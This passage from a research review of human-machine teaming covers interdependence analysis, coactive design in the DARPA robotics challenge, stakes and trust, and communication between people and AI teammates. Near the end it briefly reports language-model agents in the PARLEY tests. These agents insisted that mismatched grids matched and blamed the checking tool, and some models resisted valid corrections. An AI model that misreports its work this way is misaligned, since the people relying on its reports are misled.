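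This relationship also affects the first subtask. The drone has to stay within reach and keep some battery in reserve, so it cannot search as much ground as it otherwise could. The operator has to delay the decision until the new picture arrives. Each one's output now changes the other's work, so their interdependence has become reciprocal rather than sequential.

The designer can then work out what the relationship requires. The operator needs to see a picture of the gully, when it was taken, and how long the drone will stay nearby. There must be a way to send the drone to the gully and release it afterwards. The drone needs some signal that a decision is pending so that it will wait.

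The row on recognising survivors has a less obvious problem. If the drone sends only the images that its software classifies as people, the operator can reject a deer but cannot spot a hiker whom the software classified as a rock. The yellow rating for the operator's support would then be accurate only for false alarms. For the operator to help with misses, the drone would also have to send some of the images that its software did not classify as people.

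Who should do what depends on more than capacity. The service might have a drone that estimates danger very well and still forbid it to send people into a gully. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, add each party's willingness and external factors such as permission to the table. Willingness can depend on the role as well as the task. Someone may be happy to carry a light object alone, dislike carrying it with a robot, and welcome the robot's help when the object is heavy. They evaluated their table in two interviews with two participants each and a focus group of five experts, using a search-and-rescue scenario, and concluded that it has potential as an aid to decisions and to communication between teammates. The interviews are some evidence that the table helps people discuss a design, but they cannot show that the resulting team would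 find more hikers.

### A robot picks up a hose

The best-documented use of coactive design was in a competition that its developers won, the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had 26 teams from eight countries operate a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to cross difficult ground, attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve, and get into a vehicle and drive it. DARPA delayed all communication by at least half a second and limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions. Johnson and colleagues, competing for the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth so that the operator could stay involved.

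Their table for picking up the hose led them to treat the subtasks differently. The operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance with a half-second delay, so they put a lot of effort into the walking software. Recognising the hose was easy for the operator, so they wrote no software for it. The operator marked the hose by dragging a virtual copy onto the robot's view, then adjusted the copy 34 times over the five hose runs as the robot's estimates drifted. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the hand with full reliability, so they let both try.

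They learned most from the mistake of recording a successful grasp as a script that the robot could play back by itself. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator no longer had a chance to check it, so the grasp kept failing. They then made the script pause at each step so that the operator could see what was coming, but the operator could only deal with a bad step by aborting and writing a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the five hose runs, half of the 50 scripts needed some intervention. Eight still failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

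The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm and the other 1 per cent by the older method of controlling each joint. According to Johnson and colleagues, three of the five hose runs would have failed without that 1 per cent. A designer who had assigned arm control to whichever method usually worked best would have removed joint control.

The institute scored 52 out of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is weak evidence for coactive design, because the entrants also differed in engineering skill, software and operators, and nobody entered a second version of the same system designed without it. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The history of the script is more persuasive, because the team, the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator became better able to see and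 change the robot's actions. This was not a controlled experiment either, but the first version failed for a clear reason, which the table had shown.

Later work has tried to build some of this analysis into the machines. *Interdependence design principles in practice*, from the same institute, represents joint work as a graph of its parts, the alternative ways to do them and the information that passes between them. The graph leaves open who does what, so team members can decide as they work. The paper demonstrates this with teams of aerial and ground vehicles that play capture the flag and can adapt to changes in the activity, the surroundings or the team.

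### The hammer objection

If interdependence means only that a task requires both parties, then almost every tool is interdependent with its user, and the term cannot separate teams from anything else. Driving a nail, for example, requires both a carpenter and a hammer.

This objection applies to Johnson and colleagues more than to most. Their example of a complementary relationship is a train, whose engine and cargo car they call interdependent as long as the job is to move cargo. Hardly anyone would call an engine and a car a team. Asking whether the machine is observable, predictable and directable wouldn't help either, because a glass kettle is all three. It shows the water boiling, takes about the same time whenever someone fills it to the same line, and stops when they press the switch.

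The National Academies committee does not count guns and maps as teammates because people depend on them but they do not depend on people. This is sensible, but someone could object that a gun depends on the soldier to load and clean it, and the dispute would then be about what "depend" means.

A better way to tell a team from a sequence of steps is to ask whether the parties adjust to each other during the work. *Harder Than the Task* defines reciprocal interdependence as a relationship in which each activity's output becomes an input for the other, so that each "must adjust as work proceeds". The hammer doesn't adjust to the carpenter, though the carpenter adjusts to its weight and balance. The engine and the cargo car pull on each other, but neither changes its plan. The operator and the drone at the gully do adjust to each other, because the operator delays a decision and the drone breaks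 off its search.

This reply also covers opportunistic help. Nobody has to check the gully, but once the partners start on optional help, they have to adjust to each other. If the operator asks for a picture and then sends the crew without waiting for it, the drone loses time it could have spent searching. If the drone accepts the request but carries on searching, the operator waits for nothing.

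*Harder Than the Task* also excludes tools directly. If an AI agent creates other agents or calls them as tools, they count as part of the first agent's task, and no interdependence is recorded. That rule may be convenient for classifying benchmarks, but it would give the wrong answer here. The operator launched the drone and gave it its task, so the drone would count as part of the operator's own work no matter how much the two adjusted to each other.

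The robot with the hose is a doubtful teammate if teamwork requires mutual adjustment. It planned its footsteps around the hose that the operator had marked, but the operator seems to have done most of the adjusting. The robot's success suggests that designing for interdependence can help even when it is unclear whether the result is a team.

Some machines that few people would call teammates also pass the test. Power steering responds to every movement of the driver's hands, and the driver responds to the feel of the wheel, all while the car is moving. A stricter test could require the machine to change what it does next, not just how hard it pushes. This would exclude power steering, which has only one task, but not the drone, which can put off one part of its search to do something else. But a machine that can choose between courses of action already has some autonomy, so although mutual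 adjustment is enough to rule out the hammer, the test must also require some autonomy to rule out power steering.

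## Must something be at stake if the partner fails?

A music service that picks the next song nearly passes the test of mutual adjustment. When the listener skips a track, the service changes what it plays next, and the listener responds to that. The service also has some freedom, since nobody tells it which songs to choose. But few people would call it a teammate, perhaps because the listener loses only a few seconds when it chooses badly. O'Neill's and Verhagen's definitions require members to depend on each other for outcomes as well as activities, and researchers who study trust ask for dependence that could hurt someone.

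Social psychologists call this kind of dependence outcome interdependence. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) takes the idea from Harold Kelley, who described it as partners' control over each other's rewards and costs. It doesn't require them to do anything together. For example, a man who vacuums the living room while his partner is trying to watch television affects her evening.

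### Splitting a payoff three ways

In 1978 Kelley and John Thibaut set out a way to analyse this dependence, starting with a table of what each person gets from every combination of choices. They split one person's payoffs into the part that person controls alone, the part the partner controls, and the part that depends on how the two choices combine.

Suppose a pilot can advance or hold back, and a wingman can cover the pilot or fail to. These invented numbers show how good each result is for the pilot.

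| | Wingman covers | Wingman does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot advances | 10 | −10 |
| Pilot holds | 2 | 0 |

The row averages show the effect of the pilot's own choice. Advancing averages 0 and holding averages 1, a difference of 1. The column averages show the effect of the wingman's choice. The pilot averages 6 with cover and −5 without it, a difference of 11. The diagonal averages show the joint effect of the two choices. The pilot averages 5 when advancing with cover or holding without it, and −4 when advancing without cover or holding with it, a difference of 9.

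The pilot's result therefore depends far more on the wingman than on the pilot's own decision. The large joint effect also means that the pilot can't tell which action is better without knowing what the wingman will do, since advancing is better by 8 points with cover and holding is better by 10 without it.

By contrast, suppose a writer with a spell-checker scores 5 by using it when it works, and 4 in the other three cases. All three effects are then 0.5, and the spell-checker's failure can lower the score by at most 1 point.

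Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, applied Kelley and Thibaut's analysis to departments in a company and connected it to Thompson's types of task interdependence. In pooled work, each party controls only its own results. Sequential work adds the partner's effect, and reciprocal work adds the joint effect. They also proposed an index of dependence, which divides the sum of the squares of the partner's effect and the joint effect by that same sum plus the square of the party's own effect. The index runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence.

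The pilot scores 0.995, which seems right, but the writer scores 0.67. In Victor and Blackburn's example, a credit manager must decide whether to approve a new customer's order. The manager's own choice has an effect of 4 and matching the sales manager's decision has an effect of 2, so the formula gives 0.2. (They print 0.33, which is the result without the squares.) By this measure, the writer depends on the spell-checker more than three times as much as the credit manager depends on the sales manager. The index is a ratio, so it measures the share of someone's results that the partner affects, not whether those results matter. Dividing all the pilot's payoffs by a thousand would leave the score unchanged.

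*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) offers a better measure of the size of the stakes, which is the difference between what a person gets if the partner succeeds and what the person gets if the partner fails, given what the person has chosen to do. The pilot puts 20 points at risk by advancing but only 2 by holding. Multiplying the points at risk by the chance of failure gives the expected loss, so an advancing pilot whose wingman fails one time in ten loses 2 points on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the pilot's tolerance for risk.

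### High stakes without a team

Neither measure can identify a teammate. The numbers in the pilot's table could stay the same if the wingman were a parachute and advancing were jumping out of a plane. The table has a column for cover and a column for no cover, but it does not record whether the partner chose between them. A spell-checker is not a doctor's teammate, even though it could kill a patient by changing one drug name to another in a prescription.

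People and machines can also face a serious danger without working as a team. Lawless, Sofge and Lofaro (2023), in *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance of interdependent autonomous human machine*, summarise Lawless's case study of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. He found that the car and its operator had been acting independently of each other. The pedestrian harmed by the failure had no part in the work of either.

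Stakes therefore can't make a team by themselves. They might still be necessary, and two ideas about cooperation and trust support that view.

### Costly help and accepted risk

In evolutionary theory, cooperating means giving something up so that someone else can benefit. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to people and AI. It excludes the parachute, which gives up nothing by opening, but includes a human wingman who gives up an attack to protect the pilot.

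It is harder to say what a drone itself loses by helping. The drone that left its search to check a flooded gully used battery power and search time, but the rescue service pays for the battery, and the lost time sets back the search. Attig and colleagues want to explain when people feel that they are on a team, so they care most about whether the person perceives the machine as contributing. They also think the person has to contribute. Someone who only watches a machine work for their benefit is unlikely to feel part of a team with it.

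The second idea is that trust means accepting vulnerability. In 1995, Roger Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that this view still prevails in research on people and robots. Wagner and colleagues replace "vulnerability" with "risk", which a robot can calculate, and define trust as the belief that the partner will act to reduce a risk one has taken. In a trust fall, for example, someone leans back and expects another person to catch them. *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* (Razin and Feigh, 2019) similarly uses Kelley and Thibaut's theory to identify from the payoffs which interactions between one person and one machine require trust.

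Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, think that "risk" leaves out part of what "vulnerability" means. A person whose partner behaves unpredictably may be worried and insecure all day even if the job gets done, and Greenberg and Marble count this as a harm in itself. They also point out that a review of research on trust in AI begins with Mayer's definition but later reports an experiment by Ullman and Malle in which people said they trusted a robot more when they controlled it. Control is the main way to reduce vulnerability, so under that definition it is unclear what the experiment measured.

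This conflicts less than it seems to with the advice that partners should be able to direct each other. A pilot who can order a drone to return is still in danger in the seconds before it arrives, and the order is useless if the drone has run out of fuel. To remove the risk entirely, the pilot would have to be able to do the drone's part as well, which would leave little reason to bring the drone.

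### Putting people at risk

If stakes matter to teamwork, people should behave differently when they have something to lose. This is hard to test because most laboratory studies put little at risk and ethics committees limit how much risk researchers can impose. Greenberg and Marble object even to the investment game, a standard test of trust in which participants hand over money that a partner may not return. The experimenters supply the money, so participants probably don't feel very vulnerable to losing it.

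In an experiment called PARTNER, researchers tried to create a more convincing danger in virtual reality. A person and a robot had to escape from a series of rooms by solving puzzles that required both of them. The person could fall from a height or into a pit of hazards, and the robot could save or betray them. Because falling in virtual reality can feel like physically falling, the researchers screened out people who got vertigo. They also looked at which partner took the risky job and which took the safe one. Greenberg and Marble describe the experiment to illustrate the questions it raises and don't discuss its results, but the design addresses the main weakness of the investment game.

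Wagner and colleagues studied emergency evacuations over four years, with more than 2,168 people. Each person had to decide whether to follow a robot that offered to guide them. Unlike an operator, an evacuee can't take over the robot. The results supported parts of their theory and conflicted with others. In interpreting this behaviour, the researchers struggled mainly to tell whether people followed the robot because they trusted it or because they saw no alternative. Wagner and colleagues hold that trust requires a person to recognise that there was another option.

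People also do what robots ask when trust seems irrelevant. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over video. The robot's presence seems to explain this difference better than any judgement about risk.

A simpler test is to ask people which situations require trust. In two experiments, participants judged this for written stories or mazes, and researchers compared their answers with predictions based on the payoffs. The correlations were 0.592 for the stories and 0.406 for the mazes, so the payoffs accounted for about a third of the variation in the first experiment and a sixth in the second. This is decent evidence that people connect trust with risk, though much else seems to affect their judgement. The experiments were also about trust rather than teams, and a passenger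 can trust a bus driver without being on a team with them.

### Does the machine need something to lose?

In all these experiments, only the person is at risk. Greenberg and Marble think there is a limit to how far a drone can be a teammate because, unlike a human wingman, it can't die alongside the pilot.

Greenberg and Marble argue that people differ from machines mainly because people are persons who recognise each other as persons, which machines can't yet do and may never do. A person can suffer physical, psychological or financial harm and knows what such harm means to someone else. An autonomous system has "nothing to lose, and nothing to gain". It may compute a reward, but the reward does not affect it. Because it cannot feel vulnerable, people don't expect it to understand what they value, so they have little reason to be confident that it will act in their interests when something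 unexpected happens. Greenberg and Marble say that an imbalance of vulnerability is generally enough to undermine trust. They conclude that judgement should remain with people, but they still want designers to build machine teammates.

Wacquez and colleagues reach a similar point through sociology, using the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal. A robot can disappoint someone by breaking down, but it can't betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. Trust between people also puts obligations on both sides. Whoever accepts trust risks blame if they let the other person down, and whoever gives it is expected to stop checking up on the other. On this view both parties are vulnerable, and what people have with robots may be reliance rather than trust. Wacquez and colleagues then look for a broader idea of trust, as a practical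 way of dealing with the world, that could apply to robots too.

The opposing view, quoted from Schäfer, Esterbauer and Kubicek, is that one person can trust another without being trusted in return, so a robot need not reciprocate. Wagner's definition implies the same, since the pilot who advances risks 20 points regardless of what the drone feels.

This reply works for trust, but for teams we also need to know what a human partner's vulnerability contributes. It can give the partner a reason to try, but it helps only when what threatens one partner also threatens the other. If the pilot's death would leave the wingman alone over enemy territory, the wingman has a strong motive to provide cover. But a wingman who expects to be shot down while covering the pilot has a reason to fly home, and a drone has no such reason.

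A shared score could therefore have much the same effect as caring about a partner. Borden describes Kelley's theory that couples turn a "given" situation, in which each has their own preferences, into an "effective" one, in which each considers what the other wants. In a questionnaire study of 17 married and 15 unmarried couples, Borden found strong evidence that such changes matter in close relationships, despite some uncertainty about the measurements. A drone would not need to make this change, because its designers could give it the pilot's payoffs from the start. It would then cover the pilot whenever a wingman who cared about the pilot would, as long as the designers had scored the situation correctly.

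Greenberg and Marble would answer that having a score is not the same as having a stake. They are probably right, but it's unclear why the pilot needs the drone to have a stake if the score makes it provide cover. Their better point is about situations the designers didn't foresee. A human wingman knows without instructions that the pilot would rather lose the plane than burn to death. A drone may have no score for that choice, and the pilot may not find out until the choice arises. This is a reason to test the drone thoroughly and to be careful about what one leaves to it. A human partner with plenty to lose can also misjudge what someone else values.

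A human wingman who abandons the pilot for no good reason may face a court martial, and knowing this gives the pilot some assurance beforehand. Punishing a drone would accomplish nothing, so the people who built it and sent it out have to provide that assurance.

Some robots behave as if they were vulnerable, and the effects on people are mixed. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) describes an experiment in which Zonca and colleagues had people and a humanoid robot, iCub, make perceptual judgements and signal how much they trusted each other. The robot's judgements were extremely accurate, and the experimenters varied how much trust it showed. People did not learn from the robot when it showed high trust in them, because they took this as a sign of incompetence. In another study, people were readier to trust and collaborate with a robot that blamed itself for joint failures.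 Neither result shows that a robot needs real stakes, since people were responding to what the robot displayed.

Human teams do not require equal danger either. Mission controllers and astronauts work as a team, although only the astronauts can die if the spacecraft fails. The controllers would still feel grief and might lose their jobs, so Greenberg and Marble could fairly say that the controllers have something at stake. But if people can form a team while sharing so little of the danger, it seems wrong to rule out a team just because one member risks more than another.

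A machine's failure matters even if only the human has something to lose, and the two can still depend on each other to do the work. The drone needs the pilot's position and intentions to provide cover, even though it loses nothing if the pilot misleads it. Definitions that require interdependent outcomes fit this case only if the drone's score counts as an outcome. Anyone who rejects that would have to conclude that no present machine can be on a team, however well it works with people.

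### The price of coordination

A partner can make things worse even when it does its job. Victor and Blackburn include the cost of coordination among the things that determine a payoff, but the pilot's table omits it. Suppose that briefing the wingman, keeping track of it and answering its messages takes 3 points off the pilot's score, whether or not the cover arrives. If the wingman covers the pilot 80 per cent of the time, advancing is worth 6 points on average before this deduction and 3 after it. At 60 per cent, it is worth 2 before and −1 after. The pilot would then do better to leave the wingman at base and hold back alone, which scores 0.

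A spell-checker can add only 1 point, so coordinating with it could never be worth 3 points of effort, and nobody briefs one. The best reason to connect stakes with teamwork may be that high stakes can make the coordination a team needs worthwhile, although they do not turn a machine into a teammate. If little depends on the result, people have good reason to use the machine only when it helps.

The consequences of failure also depend on how closely the partners work together. Attig and colleagues point out that highly interdependent tasks require more coordination, and that cooperation can suffer if either partner can't coordinate. Greenberg and Marble give the example of a machine that has to hand a task back to a person. If it constantly asks for help, it is almost useless, but if it never asks, it will sometimes do something unacceptable. When it does ask, the person may be busy with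 the other work it was supposed to free them for, and will need time to understand the situation before acting. Greenberg and Marble suggest that a machine that can't continue safely might do better to alert the person and switch to something it can do, rather than rely on the person being ready to take over.

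## What must people and machines be able to tell each other?

A machine that hands a task back to a busy person has to tell them that it is stopping and what they will find when they take over. Sending and reading such messages takes time and makes up much of the work of coordination. Partners do this work because neither can see the other's information or plans.

A communication affordance is something that a channel or interface lets a partner do, such as ask a question. The US Army report *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) calls for both people and machines to have these affordances. It quotes Chen and Barnes, who argued in 2014 that agents must be able to ask questions as well as answer them, though not necessarily in words. Six affordances seem to matter most. The examples are invented and involve a drone that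 searches alongside rescuers.

| Affordance | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Report state and intent | The drone shows that it has 12 minutes of battery left and will turn east next | The rescuers make plans that rely on a drone that is about to leave |
| Volunteer information | It reports fog coming up the valley | The rescuers find out when they are in the fog |
| Ask | It asks whether a blue shape is the rescuers' own tent | It guesses, or wastes a pass |
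| Refuse | It declines to fly under a power line and suggests another route | The rescuers wait for a picture that never comes |
| Interrupt at a suitable moment | It holds a routine report while a rescuer crosses a stream, but not a warning of falling rocks | It distracts people or warns them too late |
| Repair a misunderstanding | A rescuer says "no, the other bridge" and the drone changes course | They go to different bridges |

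An early refusal is useful because the other partner can still make a different plan, although refusals are easy to mistake for defects. The right time to interrupt also changes as a team works together. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teaming, reports that people like AI teammates to volunteer information and respond quickly, but want fewer messages once the team has settled into a routine.

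### Showing intent

Designers often have a machine report its state and intent through a transparency display, which shows what it is doing, what it will do next, and sometimes why. In a study that Lyons and colleagues describe, people followed a route planner's recommendations for rerouting a drone twice as often when they could see its reasons. Compliance had risen and fallen with people's trust in the planner, but it no longer did when the reasons were displayed. Perhaps people had begun to judge each recommendation on its merits. The increase in compliance is an improvement only if the new routes were good.

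Explanations can also help after a mistake. Baker and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people used an automated decision aid that sometimes made errors. People who learned why it erred trusted it more appropriately, while some of the others distrusted a reliable aid.

A display is useful only if the information reaches the person who needs it. The National Academies committee makes this point about teams, where the member who has to act on a fact must know it, even if other members already do. People can also overlook a change on a display, as some pilots did when the cockpit automation deleted their altitude limits.

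### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know they share. A rescuer and a drone may have the same map, but a rescuer who doesn't know which map the drone has can't be sure that "the north bridge" will direct it to the right bridge.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, draw on a 1991 account by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan to explain how people build common ground. In this process, called grounding, one person presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it, perhaps with an "uh-huh" or a reply that makes sense. The partners move on when their understanding is good enough for their purpose, so they would check more carefully when choosing a landing site than a place for lunch.

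They also try to keep their combined effort low. Offering a rough description and letting the listener ask about it is often easier than composing a perfect one. In experiments from the 1960s, Robert Krauss and colleagues had people describe unfamiliar figures to each other, and the descriptions became shorter as each pair settled on its own names. In later studies, pairs often kept a name they had agreed on even when a more efficient one was available.

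Common ground fails when people misjudge what their partner knows, or when the situation changes and only one of them notices. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, gives the example of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which collided with a container ship in 2017. The bridge crew and the ship's combat information centre communicated badly, and the destroyer failed to give way. It seems a crew can also have plenty of common ground and still be wrong. Josten suggests, more tentatively, that before the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad's collision in 2018, its bridge crew had probably settled on a wrong picture of the situation and looked for information that confirmed it.

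People may also put less effort into building common ground with a machine. In a 2016 study that Poelitz and colleagues cite, Corti and Gillespie found that people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. A rescuer who assumes the drone won't understand a correction may not offer one, even when the drone could have used it.

Poelitz and colleagues also question whether a language model that adopts a person's words has any common ground with that person. It might repeat "the kneeling man" only because the phrase appears earlier in the conversation. They therefore built a puzzle that a person and GPT-4.1 can solve only by coordinating their actions as well as their words. The results matched established findings about pairs of people in some ways and clearly differed in others.

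### Pushing and pulling

Researchers say that a team member pulls information by asking for it and pushes information by sending it before anyone asks. For example, a photographer pulls information by asking a pilot for the drone's altitude, and the pilot pushes it by reporting the altitude, unasked, as the drone nears the target.

Pushing information, or sending it unprompted, saves the recipient from having to ask and wait, but the sender has to know what the recipient needs and when. Lyons and colleagues report that high-performing human teams ask fewer questions and still get all the information they need. Pulling information, or asking for it, works only if someone knows there is something to ask about. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that clinicians may never see data an AI holds if they don't know to ask for it.

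Messages are evidence that a team is thinking together only if they are relevant to the task and someone changes their understanding or plans because of them. Josten does not treat the number of messages as such evidence, and sending more isn't always better.

### The synthetic teammate

The best-known experiments on pushing and pulling in human-machine teams used a software pilot called the synthetic teammate. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports three of them. In each, a crew of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on 40-minute missions. The navigator planned the route and passed on speed and altitude limits, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer set the camera and took the pictures. For each target, the navigator had to send the pilot information, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a speed and altitude, and the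 photographer had to tell the others whether the picture was good.

The crews in the first two experiments were entirely human. Because the software would handle text better than speech, Cooke and colleagues first compared ten teams that used text chat with ten that talked over headsets. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message, and teams with shorter delays scored higher. The voice teams scored somewhat better on every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant.

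In the second experiment, the experimenters told the navigators and photographers in ten of 20 teams that their human pilot was a computer. Those teams performed about as well as the others. Their navigators and photographers liked the pilot more and were keener to work with the same pilot again. They also sent more suggestions, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a wish to control the machine, though this difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The deception may not have worked well. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the question was leading.

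The real software pilot flew in the third experiment. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built it with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought, and gave it a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still could not process the variety of messages people typed, so the researchers gave its teammates a template for writing to it.

Thirty teams flew five missions each. In ten teams the pilot was the software, in ten it was an inexperienced participant, and in ten it was an expert from the research staff who followed a script to make sure information moved at the right time. Team and pilot scores started at 1,000 and lost points for faults. Efficiency measured how quickly a team got a good picture once it reached a target.

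| Average result | Software pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, the journal report of the experiment, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude that teams with the software pilot did as well overall as the novice teams but handled targets less efficiently. The difference between their team scores was not statistically significant. Since the software was a worse pilot than the novices, its teammates may have made up for some of its failings. But with only ten teams in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a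 real difference in either direction.

Teams with the software pilot pushed the least information. Cooke and colleagues also say that these teams pulled more than they pushed, but that is hard to see in the counts they report, because the same teams also asked the fewest questions about one another's status and so communicated less overall. Questions fell sharply over the five missions in the human teams, as one would expect if people were learning to send information before anyone asked, but hardly changed in the teams with the software pilot.

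This silence mattered when the researchers surprised a team with a new target in the middle of a mission. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, analysed how the same 30 teams responded and found that those with the software pilot coordinated significantly less than the human teams. They attribute the poorer handling of these surprises by teams with the software pilot to this weaker coordination and a lack of anticipation.

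In earlier tests with simple software agents as teammates, the software had scored 889 as a pilot, better than the average human. With human teammates, it scored 608. Teamwork may not explain the whole difference, because the software also had technical faults. In four missions it stopped responding to its teammates, and the researchers had to estimate the missing team scores statistically. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novices', so a few very low scores may have pulled its average down.

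Only the expert's teams improved their scores significantly over the missions. The expert communicated in a limited, scripted way but sent and requested information at the right time. The expert was also the best pilot, so communication can't explain the whole advantage. Still, a pilot could evidently be an excellent teammate with a narrow range of messages.

### What language models have changed

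A current language model wouldn't need the template. It can understand a misspelt request, explain an answer, and ask what someone meant. This removes the synthetic teammate's most obvious obstacle, but a pilot that understands every question may still fail to report the altitude before anyone asks.

Models still have difficulty anticipating what users need. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on needs that users had implied but not stated. The models struggled to offer something useful after finishing a task, and their scores on six standard benchmarks were poor predictors of how well they would do it.

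*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied anticipation over many sessions with the same user. Eight leading models first handled everyday tasks for users played by another language model. The users had hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, which the models could ask about during these tasks. Later the user was offline and the model had to decide alone, for example whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

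The models were 62 to 77 points more accurate on the later tasks when they were given the relevant preference. A large gap was inevitable, because the researchers had kept only tasks that a model would normally fail without the preference. The more informative result is that telling the models to ask about standing preferences closed at most 15.5 per cent of the gap. The models had the transcripts of earlier sessions, and Wu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to questions the models never asked, rather than to poor memory. For 72 per cent of the preferences, at least one earlier task had involved a similar kind of action, so the models often had a natural occasion to ask, though a human assistant might not think of every useful question either.

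Models also have trouble reporting that they lack information or have made a mistake. *ProactiveBench* (2026) tests whether models that process images request more input when a picture doesn't show enough, and finds that current models' ability to do so is limited. In *PARLEY* (2026), pairs of language-model agents solved puzzles in which each agent had different information. In one puzzle, a checking tool reported that their two grids still differed in one place, but both agents replied that the grids matched perfectly and attributed the reported difference to the tool. In another, an agent submitted "pink flip-flop" as an answer, was told it was wrong, and submitted it again.

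Corrections from people don't always help. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that some of the five models it tested almost completely resisted proper corrections, while others accepted improper ones. A model that accepts every correction is no easier to work with than one that resists them, because its agreement doesn't show that it has understood.

People therefore do most of the work of fixing misunderstandings. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and Shadbolt, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built with language models. It describes users who have to work out what went wrong, supply missing assumptions and correct the same kind of response repeatedly. It argues that collaboration breaks down when a system looks like a partner but is less able to build common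 ground than that appearance suggests.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that people who answer a model's clarifying questions will feel understood and then check its answer less carefully, even if it contains errors. Asking is still better than guessing, but a model can ask good questions and then give a wrong answer.

These weaknesses may not be permanent. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) describes a model trained to notice missing details and ask about them, and human judges favoured its questions by 42 per cent. Most of the 2026 results come from tests with simulated users or pairs of models, and newer models may do better.

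Anticipation may not require much intelligence in routine work. The photographer needs the speed and altitude before every target, so a designer could instruct a model to report them, much as the expert pilot's script did. Anticipating what the photographer will need is harder when a new target appears and the usual sequence no longer applies.

A team's communication can also drop even when its machine communicates often. In an experiment from *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI agent communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates. As the task became harder, all-human teams communicated slightly more, while teams with the AI communicated less. The people may have been concentrating on their own part of the work. If so, improving how the machine communicates would solve only part of the problem.

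### Partners who hardly talk

Some partners coordinate well with little or no language. Two people carrying a stretcher feel each other's movements through the handles. In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate by giving a few permitted kinds of hint. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) examines conversations between people playing the puzzle game Portal together and finds that they built common ground by looking, moving and using objects as well as by speaking.

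People can talk much less when they can see their partner's work. Poelitz and colleagues describe studies by Robert Kraut and others in which pairs worked on a task with or without a shared view of it. When one partner could see the other pick up the right piece, neither had to confirm that the instruction was understood. When the researchers reduced the view, the pairs talked more and took longer. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) similarly says that team members who share an understanding of the task and of each other don't always need to communicate explicitly, because they can predict what their teammates will do.

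Teamwork therefore can't require language. A warehouse robot could meet the communication criterion without words if it slows down when a worker reaches for a shelf and the worker can tell from its movements where it is going.

Watching also has to go both ways. If a rescuer can follow a drone through binoculars but the drone can't detect the rescuer, only the rescuer can adjust. Even a shared view can mislead. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw the work from different angles could still follow its progress, but the view no longer helped them understand each other. If a rescuer directs a drone to "the ridge on the right" while it is facing the other way, it may go to the wrong ridge.

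Some two-way signal seems necessary, because without one the partners could adjust to each other only by luck. But this requirement excludes very few machines, since even a lift has buttons and a floor display.

Language can convey things that nobody prepared for. A narrow channel works when the partners already know what each signal means and which situations are likely to arise. The stretcher carriers can feel a stumble at once, but the person behind couldn't tell the person in front, just by tugging on the handles, that the helicopter will now land across the river.

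## What must a machine be able to do to hold a role?

Three of the five definitions of human-machine teaming require each teammate to have a role. A drone that tells the stretcher carriers in plain English where the helicopter will land doesn't necessarily have a role in the rescue, because a loudspeaker could relay the same message. O'Neill and colleagues add that the role must be one a person would otherwise have to fill. Read strictly, this condition would exclude a search dog, because no person can track a hiker by scent, yet the National Academies committee counts dogs as possible teammates. Perhaps the condition means only that the team would have a gap without the machine. But a missing camera would also leave a gap, so a role must involve more than being useful.

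### Tasks, functions and roles

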